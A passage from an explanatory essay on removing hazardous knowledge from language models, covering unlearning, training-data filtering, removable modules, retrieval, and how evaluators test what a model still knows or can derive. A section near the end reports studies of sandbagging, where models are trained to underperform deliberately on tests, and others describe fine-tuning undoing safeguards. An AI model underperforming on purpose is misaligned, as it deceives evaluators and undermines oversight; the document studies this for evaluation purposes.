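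Facts that appeared in a model's training data in three different wordings were harder to remove than facts that appeared in only one. But removal became easier when the facts to be kept had varied wordings, or when all the facts did. Wu and colleagues think varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more orderly way, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies.

The arrangement of facts within a text mattered more. When each text contained a single fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph mixed facts to be removed with facts to be kept, scores dropped to about 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons, which means the methods destroyed both together. Removing everything in the paragraph helped, as did having each fact in its own sentence in the original text.

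These experiments measured whether the models could still complete sentences about the facts, not whether unlearning removed the facts from the weights. They also used fine-tuned facts, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. If selective removal fails on those, it will probably also fail on a hazard learned in pre-training, where one paragraph of a cleaning guide may explain both how to use bleach and what not to mix with it.

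Wu and colleagues suggest writing training text so that material a developer may later want to remove is separate from the rest. Their proposal is meant for requests that nobody can predict, such as a celebrity asking a developer to remove family details. Developers know about many hazards before training begins, however, and can try to leave information about them out of the data.

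## If the material was never in the training data, what can the model still do with documents and tools?

If data filtering works, the resulting model was never trained on the hazardous material, unlike a model that has undergone unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some with a set of biology topics in the training data and some without. Comparing the two kinds provides a control that most relearning tests lack. The researchers also used the models to test what a filtered model can do when given the missing text.

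### Training without a topic

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The topics came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any training document that contains two or more technical terms from a list, which a language model compiled from journal papers on the unwanted topics. The second uses a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. Nearly all the example papers were scientific articles, so the researchers also trained the classifier on versions rewritten as lectures, exams and ordinary articles, to help it recognise the same facts in other kinds of text. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for model training.

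The paper's "strong filter" skips the classifier and removes everything the first filtering stage flags. The "weak filter" does the same for most of training, but uses the classifier during a short final period of training on higher-quality text.

| Filter | Documents removed (main stage, final stage) | Biology, all options shown | Biology, each option rated alone | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
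| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing scores 25% on the biology questions. Models trained on filtered data still scored about ten points higher when they saw all four options, perhaps because the options contained clues. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the strong filter reduced the score to the level of guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

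However, the experiment shows only that a filter can keep a fairly weak model from learning a modest amount of the material. The researchers trained their models only until they reached 50% on the full benchmark, and on the harder version the unfiltered model scored just 11 points above guessing.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the topic by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about it. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models held up more than ten times as long.

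Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text is a better test of what the weights contained. It teaches a model no specialist biology, but it can undo a safeguard that only blocks recall. It quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes text on a forbidden topic. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, as we'd expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

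To improve on filtering, the researchers wrote false documents about the topic and added them to the last stage of training, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to teach. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling material on the subject was enough to help the models exploit clues in the questions.

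### Does filtering still work on larger models?

For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed medicine from the training data, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep neighbouring biology. One filter removed whole documents. The other removed only medical words and phrases, because a harmless document can contain a few unwanted sentences. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

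The effect was measured by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as well as a filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, it would need about a thirtieth as much computation if that model had the document filter, and less than a seven-thousandth if it had the word-level filter. Both filters became more effective as the models grew.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that much of what a small model learns about any subject is general language, which it can learn just as well from the text left after filtering. A larger model would go on to learn the subject itself, which filtering prevents.

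The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few that a search tool puts in its context. Their best word-level classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time, and deliberately adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective. The largest models in all these experiments are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

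Some evidence on how hard it is to undo a filter comes from protein language models, which take in proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with viral proteins (unfiltered) and without them (filtered), at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered one. On other proteins, the two models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

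But further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even at the largest size. The cost did rise with size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though the researchers trained each model only once and the trend is therefore rough. They also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. (They describe those models as having recovered within the 10,000 steps, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reports that they resisted for that long.)

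Filtering is therefore durable mainly by comparison with unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after word-level filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method described in the last section. Undoing either one costs little for someone who knows how to fine-tune a model and already has the missing material. Most of the relevant protein data is public. For other subjects, finding good material may be the harder part, and O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000.

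A filtered model that regains a subject in this way has learned it from the new text. This is consistent with a claim that the original weights lack the subject, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release them.

### Keeping a subject in a removable part

A filter can remove only what someone has labelled, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge. Some researchers therefore let a model train on the unwanted text but try to confine what it learns from that text to a part of the model they can remove.

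Roland and colleagues add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. For example, text on virology passes through both the main network and the virology module. Each training step on that text changes the module, but only some of the steps change the main network. The developer can then switch off or delete the module, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

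The researchers tested this on models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module removed, a model did about as badly on that module's subject as a filtered model. When half the training text had no labels, removing the module left less unwanted knowledge than filtering did. The filtered models knew the unwanted subjects about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while the models with modules removed knew them about as well as one 60% of the way through. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns about that subject from unlabelled text.

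Turning a module back on restores the model's knowledge of that module's subject, so a developer who uses this method can claim that a copy of the model doesn't know the subject only if that copy lacks the module. The durability test was also light, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

Developers might also combine filtering with unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined ordinary training on filtered text with steps of gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method. At 1 billion weights, their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

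### Supplying the missing passage

All these methods change what the weights contain, but none of them stops a model from using information in documents it is given. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers on the removed topics. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without help, and hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The model being tested received only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

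The filtered and unfiltered models all performed well on the open-book version. This makes sense because the filter removed only text about certain topics and left the text a model needs to learn how to find an answer in a paragraph.

However, if the test questions worked as intended, any careful reader could have answered them using the abstract. A good score therefore shows only that a filtered model can find a stated fact and match it to an answer option. It doesn't show that the model could apply the fact to a new situation, notice a mistake in the passage, or combine the fact with something in another paper.

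Circuit breaking did impair the models' use of the passages, and the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. None of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

If a model can use supplied text, a developer that keeps its weights private could store specialist knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts. The same filtered model could then help a vetted virologist without giving everyone else the same help. This control fails if the model can also search the open web and the material is there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that retrieval tools limit what any change to training can guarantee.

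### Defining a concept the model never saw

If a passage states the answer, the model can simply use it. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user can often restore a missing concept without such a passage, by describing it in terms the model already has. They call the smallest pieces of knowledge "axioms" and anything people define from them "theorems". In the first section's example, "striped" is an axiom and "tiger" is a theorem, so a user can restore the concept of a tiger by describing a big striped cat.

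Write M for the original model, M̂ for the model without the concept, and X̂ for questions about it. The claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

In words, the model without the concept answers roughly as the original would, once the right prompt comes before the question.

The argument applies even to a model that never saw the concept, so better unlearning would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter user inputs and model outputs. They expect these filters to be limited too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context.

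A definition supplied by the user can replace missing training data only if the model knows the words in it. One sentence can define a tiger for a model that has never read about one, because nobody would filter out words like "striped". The definition of a specialist topic will probably use terms that appear mostly in specialist papers, which are the papers a filter removes. The user would then have to define those terms, and the terms in those definitions, until the model knew every word used. For an advanced laboratory technique, that might take most of a textbook.

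Some filtering experiments suggest that a filtered model may have little to build on. When a question contained a medical term, Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat the term but almost always used it wrongly. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The question didn't define the term, so this doesn't directly test the argument. The models were also small, and a larger one might make better guesses from the rest of its knowledge.

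The protein models relied heavily on examples of the particular thing they had to predict. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, even though the models had still trained on many others. Related knowledge was a poor substitute, but it helped. Fine-tuning a filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins alone raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning still scored 0.091 higher.

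When the premises are rare, the tiger argument probably works better for repeating a supplied fact than for reasoning with it. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't necessarily contradict this. The filtered models answered questions about abstracts on topics they had hardly read about, but a reader can often find an answer by matching words in the question to words in the text, without understanding either.

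If the model's context is long enough, a user can also supply more than a definition, such as the textbook chapters that explain the missing terms. The model then has to connect many unfamiliar statements. With reasoning switched off, the models in Detkov and colleagues' study mostly failed to do this over long chains of statements, though writing down the steps should help.

Removing the premises therefore protects a fact mainly by making the user find more text and the model work through it. A fact that rests on an unpublished measurement is better protected, because the user has no document to supply.

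### What does the model add to the document?

*Deep Ignorance* briefly addresses worries about retrieval, arguing that if a search tool can find the harmful information, people could use the tool themselves, so the model probably offers them little extra. For example, someone who has found a web page saying that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas doesn't need a chatbot to repeat it.

This seems right when a single sentence contains the whole fact. Most of the open-book questions were designed this way, so good scores on them are no evidence that the model would have helped anyone. But the reply is flawed because having access to a document is not the same as being able to use it. A model could also help a person find the right documents, choose between them, or understand them, and filtering probably affects each of these differently.

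Finding a document often requires knowing what to search for. A person who notices a sharp smell while cleaning might search for "bad smell bathroom", while a chemist would search for the name of the gas. A model that never read about the subject may not know the name either, so filtering its training data removes some of the help it could give with searching. But a model connected to a search tool can still try a hundred vague searches, read every result, and pick up the right terms as it goes.

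Choosing between documents is harder without background knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained probes on their filtered models to sort text by subject. The probes could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the probes struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might recognise which papers belong to the right field but have trouble judging which one answers the question, or which one is wrong.

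A filtered model probably remains most useful for explaining documents. A beginner may not be able to follow a technical paper, and putting difficult text into plain words is largely a general skill, which filtering leaves intact. But the explanation may be wrong. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote fluently that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer, and a beginner couldn't catch a similar mistake in an explanation of a technical paper. An expert could catch it but has less need of the explanation.

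None of the filtering studies measured this kind of help. A suitable test would give one group the documents and another group the same documents plus the filtered model, then compare their results on a harmless task that beginners usually fail. A weak filtered model might add almost nothing, while a stronger one trained on text filtered the same way might add a lot, because searching, comparing sources and explaining all depend on general ability. The reply in *Deep Ignorance* could therefore hold for its own models, which have 6.9 billion weights, but not for a much more capable one.

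Even then, Rathi and Radford see an advantage for the developer. A model working through an unfamiliar subject will need to write a long chain of thought, which gives a monitoring system much more to examine than a short question and answer would. This helps only while the developer is running the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the monitor.

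## Which test gives evidence about which kind of knowledge?

A filtered model can fail a closed-book question and pass the open-book version, because the two tests measure different things. This table shows what each common test measures.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain closed-book question | That question brings the fact out, unless the model guessed or inferred it | That question doesn't bring it out | Retrievable |
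| Rewordings and reversed questions | At least one route to the fact works | None of the routes tried works | Retrievable |
| Completion of training-like text, thinking off | The weights carry the fact, if the passage doesn't give it away | The model probably didn't keep it from that text, but may have learned it from another | Stored |
| Multiple choice | The model prefers the right option, through knowledge or through clues | It has no usable link to the fact, or something disrupts its answers | Stored, weakly |
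| Probe | The model's internal activity carries information about the answer | The probe found none, perhaps because of the wording | Stored |
| Relearning | The weights carry the fact, if a never-trained model gains much less from the same training | Some evidence of absence, if the test can find facts known to be blocked | Stored |
| Questions with thinking on | A user can get the fact, by recall or by inference | Neither worked with that much thinking | Retrievable or derivable |
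| Tasks with documents and tools | The model can reach the fact with those materials | Those materials, tools and time weren't enough | Derivable |

A pass is usually stronger evidence than a failure, because a wrong answer has many possible causes. But this holds only if the model couldn't have answered correctly without the knowledge being tested, and in multiple-choice tests it often can.

### Right answers without the knowledge

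The questions in WMDP-Bio have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. It also tested three models on the options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right option for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions.

The researchers dropped those 405 questions to make the test fairer, but the questions seem to measure some real knowledge too. The unfiltered model scored 73% on them and the strongly filtered model 49%. On the remaining questions, they scored about 43% and 35%. If clues alone gave the answers away, filtering shouldn't have lowered the score by 24 points. A model that knows some biology can often tell which option is a true statement, even without seeing the question.

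Asking the model to rate each option without seeing the others removes some of the clues and can change its score a lot. The same Llama 3.1 8B weights scored 72% on the full benchmark in its usual form and 46% when rating the options separately, on only the questions that suit that format.

A low score can also come from unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out biology content. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model's low score probably came from a lack of knowledge.

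Written answers avoid the problem of clues in the options, but they need marking. A common automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words that an answer shares with the correct one. A wrong answer such as "The author's books focus on psychology" shares most of its words with the correct answer, "The author's books focus on leadership." *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested such measures on 30 small models that had trained on a set of invented facts and 30 that hadn't. If you pick one model from each group at random, ROUGE gives the model trained on the facts the higher score only 79% of the time.

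### Wrong answers despite the knowledge

Tests most often miss knowledge because they elicit it weakly, for example by asking a single plain question. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models tenfold. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording made no significant difference for ordinary models. But unlearning trains a model against particular texts or questions, so the model may well still answer when a question is worded differently. Testing an unlearned model therefore requires a wider range of questions than testing an ordinary one.

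A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so an evaluator who marks refusals as wrong answers may conclude that the model lacks knowledge it has.

Unlearning can also break a model's ability to answer at all. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model unlearned with NPO, a training method that uses the unwanted answers as negative examples. The model scored 26% on WMDP-Bio, about what guessing would give. Its free-form answers were gibberish, and when the researchers added a fifth option to the test, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time.

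That 26% should have looked suspicious anyway, because a model that merely lacked the knowledge should probably have scored well above it. The strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which had trained on very little of the material, scored 40% on the full benchmark because it could still use the clues. The comparison is rough, since the two models differ in other ways.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which. When the second team could prompt the models and probe their internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. When it could also fine-tune the models,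 it classified two correctly.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming, so the second team couldn't rely on it to tell them apart. This matters less for a hazard check, because the evaluator mainly needs to know the model's best score. However, the demonstration must not teach the facts under test. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform for an experiment may be easier to restore than models that come to underperform on their own. They add that a developer could cause underperformance by accident, through shallow unlearning.

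Psychologists have long used a multiple-choice test to detect faked memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. On 200 questions with four equally tempting options each, a guesser would get 50 right on average and has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 30 or fewer.

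Small models that were told to underperform, however, favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks option B will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread across four options, whatever it knows. So a score far below chance is good evidence of knowledge, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out.

### What a thousand failures rule out

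Suppose an evaluator samples n independent answers to a question and the model never states the fact. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This gives the first section's bound of 0.3% after 1,000 failures. If the true rate were that high, 1,000 further attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

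1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A run of 1,000 failed attempts can't rule out that the model would very probably produce the fact if someone tried another 1,000 times. The true success rate may be far lower than this would require, or zero.

The test therefore has to include many more attempts than the person it is meant to guard against would make. To be 95% confident that someone making 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator has to rule out any per-attempt success rate above about 0.005%, which takes roughly 58,000 attempts with no successes.

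Even 58,000 failures are evidence only about the prompt that produced them. Each prompt has its own success rate, and the reversal curse shows that these rates can differ greatly. Suppose a model always states the warning about bleach and ammonia in response to one wording in 50, and never in response to the others. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and samples it 1,000 times has a 98% chance of missing the warning. Sampling 1,000 random wordings once each would almost certainly reveal it. With 200 wordings and five samples of each, the chance of missing it is about 2%.

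When the wordings vary, the 3/n bound applies to the average rate across wordings of that kind, so it doesn't cover a determined user who chooses wordings more cleverly. It also doesn't apply to facts that sampling hardly ever reaches, such as those Gekhman and colleagues detected with a probe after 1,000 failed sampling attempts.

### Leak@k

Tests of unlearning often look only at the single most probable answer, although chatbots normally sample from many. *Leak@k* measures what repeated sampling adds. For each question, the model gives k answers, each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the supposedly forgotten fact it reveals, and

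leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)]

In words, it is the expected score of the most revealing of the k answers. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the researchers can sample n answers, count the c that are right, and estimate leak@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the sample include at least one right one. If 2 of 200 answers are right, leak@1 is 1% and leak@128 is 87%.

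Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question about TOFU's invented authors. The table shows leak@k as a percentage for unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| Retrained without the material | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
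| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

The 74.5% for NPO is less damning than it looks, because a model that never learned the facts scores 62.2%. With 128 tries, guesses often succeed. In a similar test on news articles, one question was which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the article gave the right number, 669, within 64 answers, presumably by trying numbers close to 666.

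The ratio R from the relearning tests corrects for this by placing a model on a scale from 0 (the never-trained model) to 1 (the original model). At k = 128, R is 0.47 for NPO and 0.81 for gradient difference. Both methods left information behind, but NPO left much less than the raw score implies.

RULE repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and also trains the model against those that reveal the facts. Its score of 4.1% is excellent for stopping users from getting the answers, but it is poor evidence of erasure, because a model that had never learned the facts would guess right far more often. Unless the RULE model has stopped giving definite answers about these authors, it must be avoiding the right ones, which means its weights still contain information about which answers are right.

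Leakage also depends on sampling settings such as top-p, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens. On TOFU, leakage rose steeply with k when top-p was high but barely rose when it was low. An evaluator who tests only a low top-p can therefore miss most of the leakage, and anyone who has the weights can set top-p higher.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) more cautiously calculates an upper bound on the expected leakage. It tested a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. Single answers suggested that the model had forgotten, but for 38% of the questions the bound was above 10%. As with the 3/n rule, the bound is the leakage that the test couldn't rule out, and the actual leakage may be lower.

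### Comparison models and control facts

The retrained model in the *Leak@k* experiments is also useful in almost every other test. It never saw the material, so anything it gets right comes from clues, guesses or inference. Its score with thinking off shows how well a model can do from clues and guesses, and the increase with thinking on shows how much it can derive from the knowledge that remains.

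A comparison model can also help show how much of a fact remains inside an unlearned model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, run the original model on a sentence containing the fact and replace its internal activity at one layer with that of the never-trained model. The probability of the right answer falls because the replacement lacks the fact. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activity. If the probability falls as far, unlearning has erased the fact at that layer. If it hardly falls, the original model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activity. For example, if the logarithm of the probability falls by 2 with the never-trained model and by 0.5 with the unlearned one, unlearning has erased a quarter of the fact at that layer.

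Averaged over the layers that matter, this score was the best of 20 measures at telling models with the knowledge from models without it. Given a random pair with one of each, it ranked them correctly 97% of the time, against 72% for ROUGE. Lee and colleagues tested it mainly on a model with 1 billion weights, using invented facts added by fine-tuning. The score might also miss a fact that the unlearned model holds in a form the original model can't read.

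Cost is the obstacle to running this comparison. The computing contract that covered all the pre-training for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, and the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A developer might have to run the comparison on smaller models and assume that the results carry over to larger ones.

Using control facts, which are harmless facts put through the same tests, takes much less effort. If the model fails on both the control facts and the hazardous ones, either the test is too weak or the model doesn't retain facts of that sort, so the failure isn't evidence that filtering or unlearning worked. If it passes on the controls and fails on the hazardous facts, something has affected the hazardous facts in particular. That could be filtering, unlearning, refusal or deliberate underperformance, and the control results don't show which.

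The controls have to be about as rare as the hazards. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts was about 20 points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, so an evaluator who compared rare hazards with popular controls could find a large gap even in an unmodified model. The controls should also come from similar documents, have similar kinds of answers, and be tested with questions that run in the same direction.

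### Working through a set of results

Suppose a developer has unlearned 100 facts about household products that people shouldn't mix, and claims that the model is now unaware of them. An evaluator has the original model, the unlearned one, a third that never saw the facts, and 100 equally rare facts about removing stains to use as controls. These invented results are the percentages of facts that each model got right:

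| Test | Original | Unlearned | Never trained | Unlearned, on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55 | 4 | 3 | 54 |
| Any of ten rewordings and reversals | 70 | 9 | 6 | 69 |
| Completion of the source text | 85 | 41 | 5 | 84 |
| Multiple choice | 80 | 35 | 36 | 79 |
| Multiple choice after relearning other facts | 82 | 69 | 39 | Not run |
| Plain question with thinking on | 74 | 24 | 23 | 73 |
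| Question with a relevant document | 95 | 94 | 94 | 95 |

On the plain questions, the unlearned model does no better than one that never saw the facts. It still answers 54% of the control questions correctly, so the test isn't too hard and the facts aren't too rare. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that unlearning had worked.

The 35% score on multiple choice is above the 25% expected from guessing, but the never-trained model scores 36%. The options must contain clues, so the 35% score is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

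The completion test gives a different result. With 100 facts, chance could easily produce a gap of a few points, but not the gap between 41% and 5%. So at least a third of the facts are still in the weights, and anyone with the opening of the source text can retrieve them.

For the relearning test, the evaluator fine-tunes each model on 80 of the hazardous facts and tests it on the other 20, then repeats this until every fact has been held out once. R is (69 − 39) / (82 − 39), or about 70%. If the facts are independent, most of what the original model knew has probably survived, including facts that completion didn't bring out.

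With thinking on, the never-trained model rises from 3% to 23%. It can't be recalling these facts, so it must be working out about 20 of them from ordinary chemistry. The unlearned model does no better, which suggests that thinking isn't helping it recover the facts it still stores. With a document, all the models get nearly everything right, so that row contains no information about the weights.

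Whether the developer's claim is true depends on what "unaware" meant. If it meant that the weights lack the facts, the claim is false. If it meant that the model doesn't state them in response to ordinary questions, the claim is true for the wordings tested. If it meant that the model can't work them out, the claim is false for about 20 facts without help, and for nearly all of them when the user supplies a document.

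If the unlearned model had scored 5% on completion and 40% after relearning, the claim about the weights would have had good support, and the results on derivation would still have held. Without the never-trained model for comparison, the evaluator would probably have attributed the 35% on multiple choice and the 24% with thinking to leftover knowledge, and couldn't have told how much of the 69% after relearning was newly learned.

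## What do developers' own hazard checks rule out today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their new models against published thresholds for dangerous abilities. In biology and chemistry, the thresholds concern what a person could do with the model's help. A dangerous answer counts the same whether the model remembered it, worked it out or found it online. The checks therefore cover derivable knowledge but don't distinguish it from stored knowledge, and a model can fall below a threshold while storing many hazardous facts.

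### Thresholds for help

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for help with novel ones, CB-2. It reports its tests of each new model in a system card. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but judges that it does not reach CB-2. Anthropic calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

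In an outside review of the same decision for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already assumes several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

OpenAI's lower threshold, High, covers a model that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quote is from OpenAI's GPT-5 page, as archived by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could do this but took precautions anyway, so a High rating may simply mean that OpenAI couldn't rule the ability out.

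The higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert create a novel threat, or carry out the whole process using tools without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the two levels and rates GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model released in November, as High in biology and chemistry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it is beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology.

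The definitions may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but in late October *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still used the thresholds from the April 2025 version.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, describes the company's critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. In July 2026, Helen King, a vice president at the company, told Axios that its models had not reached this threshold, citing tests that Google runs throughout development (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Her statement concerns risk, so the models could still store hazardous facts.

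### From knowledge questions to simulated laboratories

Developers use many kinds of test to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports questions about biological weapons, long virology tasks, questioning by experts, and uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists questioning by experts, two uplift trials, and several automated tests, only one of which is for CB-2.

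OpenAI's tests also range from knowledge to practical work. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists questions about biological risk, open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting problems and predictions about how proteins behave. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". That setting gives the model its best chance of deriving an answer, which suits a threshold based on the help a model can give. But it also means a correct answer could be either recalled or derived. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a failure at any setting doesn't establish a true upper bound.

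One of OpenAI's newer tests, Bio-Probe, comes close to isolating derivation. According to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. It shouldn't have stored unpublished results, so it has to infer them from other knowledge. However, 21 results are too few to measure this ability precisely.

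Other tests give the model tools or documents. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that a version without biological safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. Another firm, Sequitur Research, had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, according to Turner.

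An evaluator can also mix recall and search by accident. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's test of specialised biology from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that the original score came from a run with web search on, while the models it was compared with had search off. The correction is small, but readers of the first score couldn't have known that it partly measured what the model could look up.

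### The same weights with fewer refusals

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much knowledge refusals can hide. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved biology laboratories in October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. The two differ in which requests they answer and who may use them. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of a set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. When OpenAI took each model's most common answer from 32 attempts, GPT-Rosalind-6 was right 78.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%.

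An evaluator who read this 15-point gap as a difference in knowledge would be wrong, because the weights are identical. The raw scores also depend on how the evaluator treats refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 questions out of 100 and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. There are three reasonable ways to report the result:

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 56% |
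| Leave them out | 80% |
| Count them as right | 86% |

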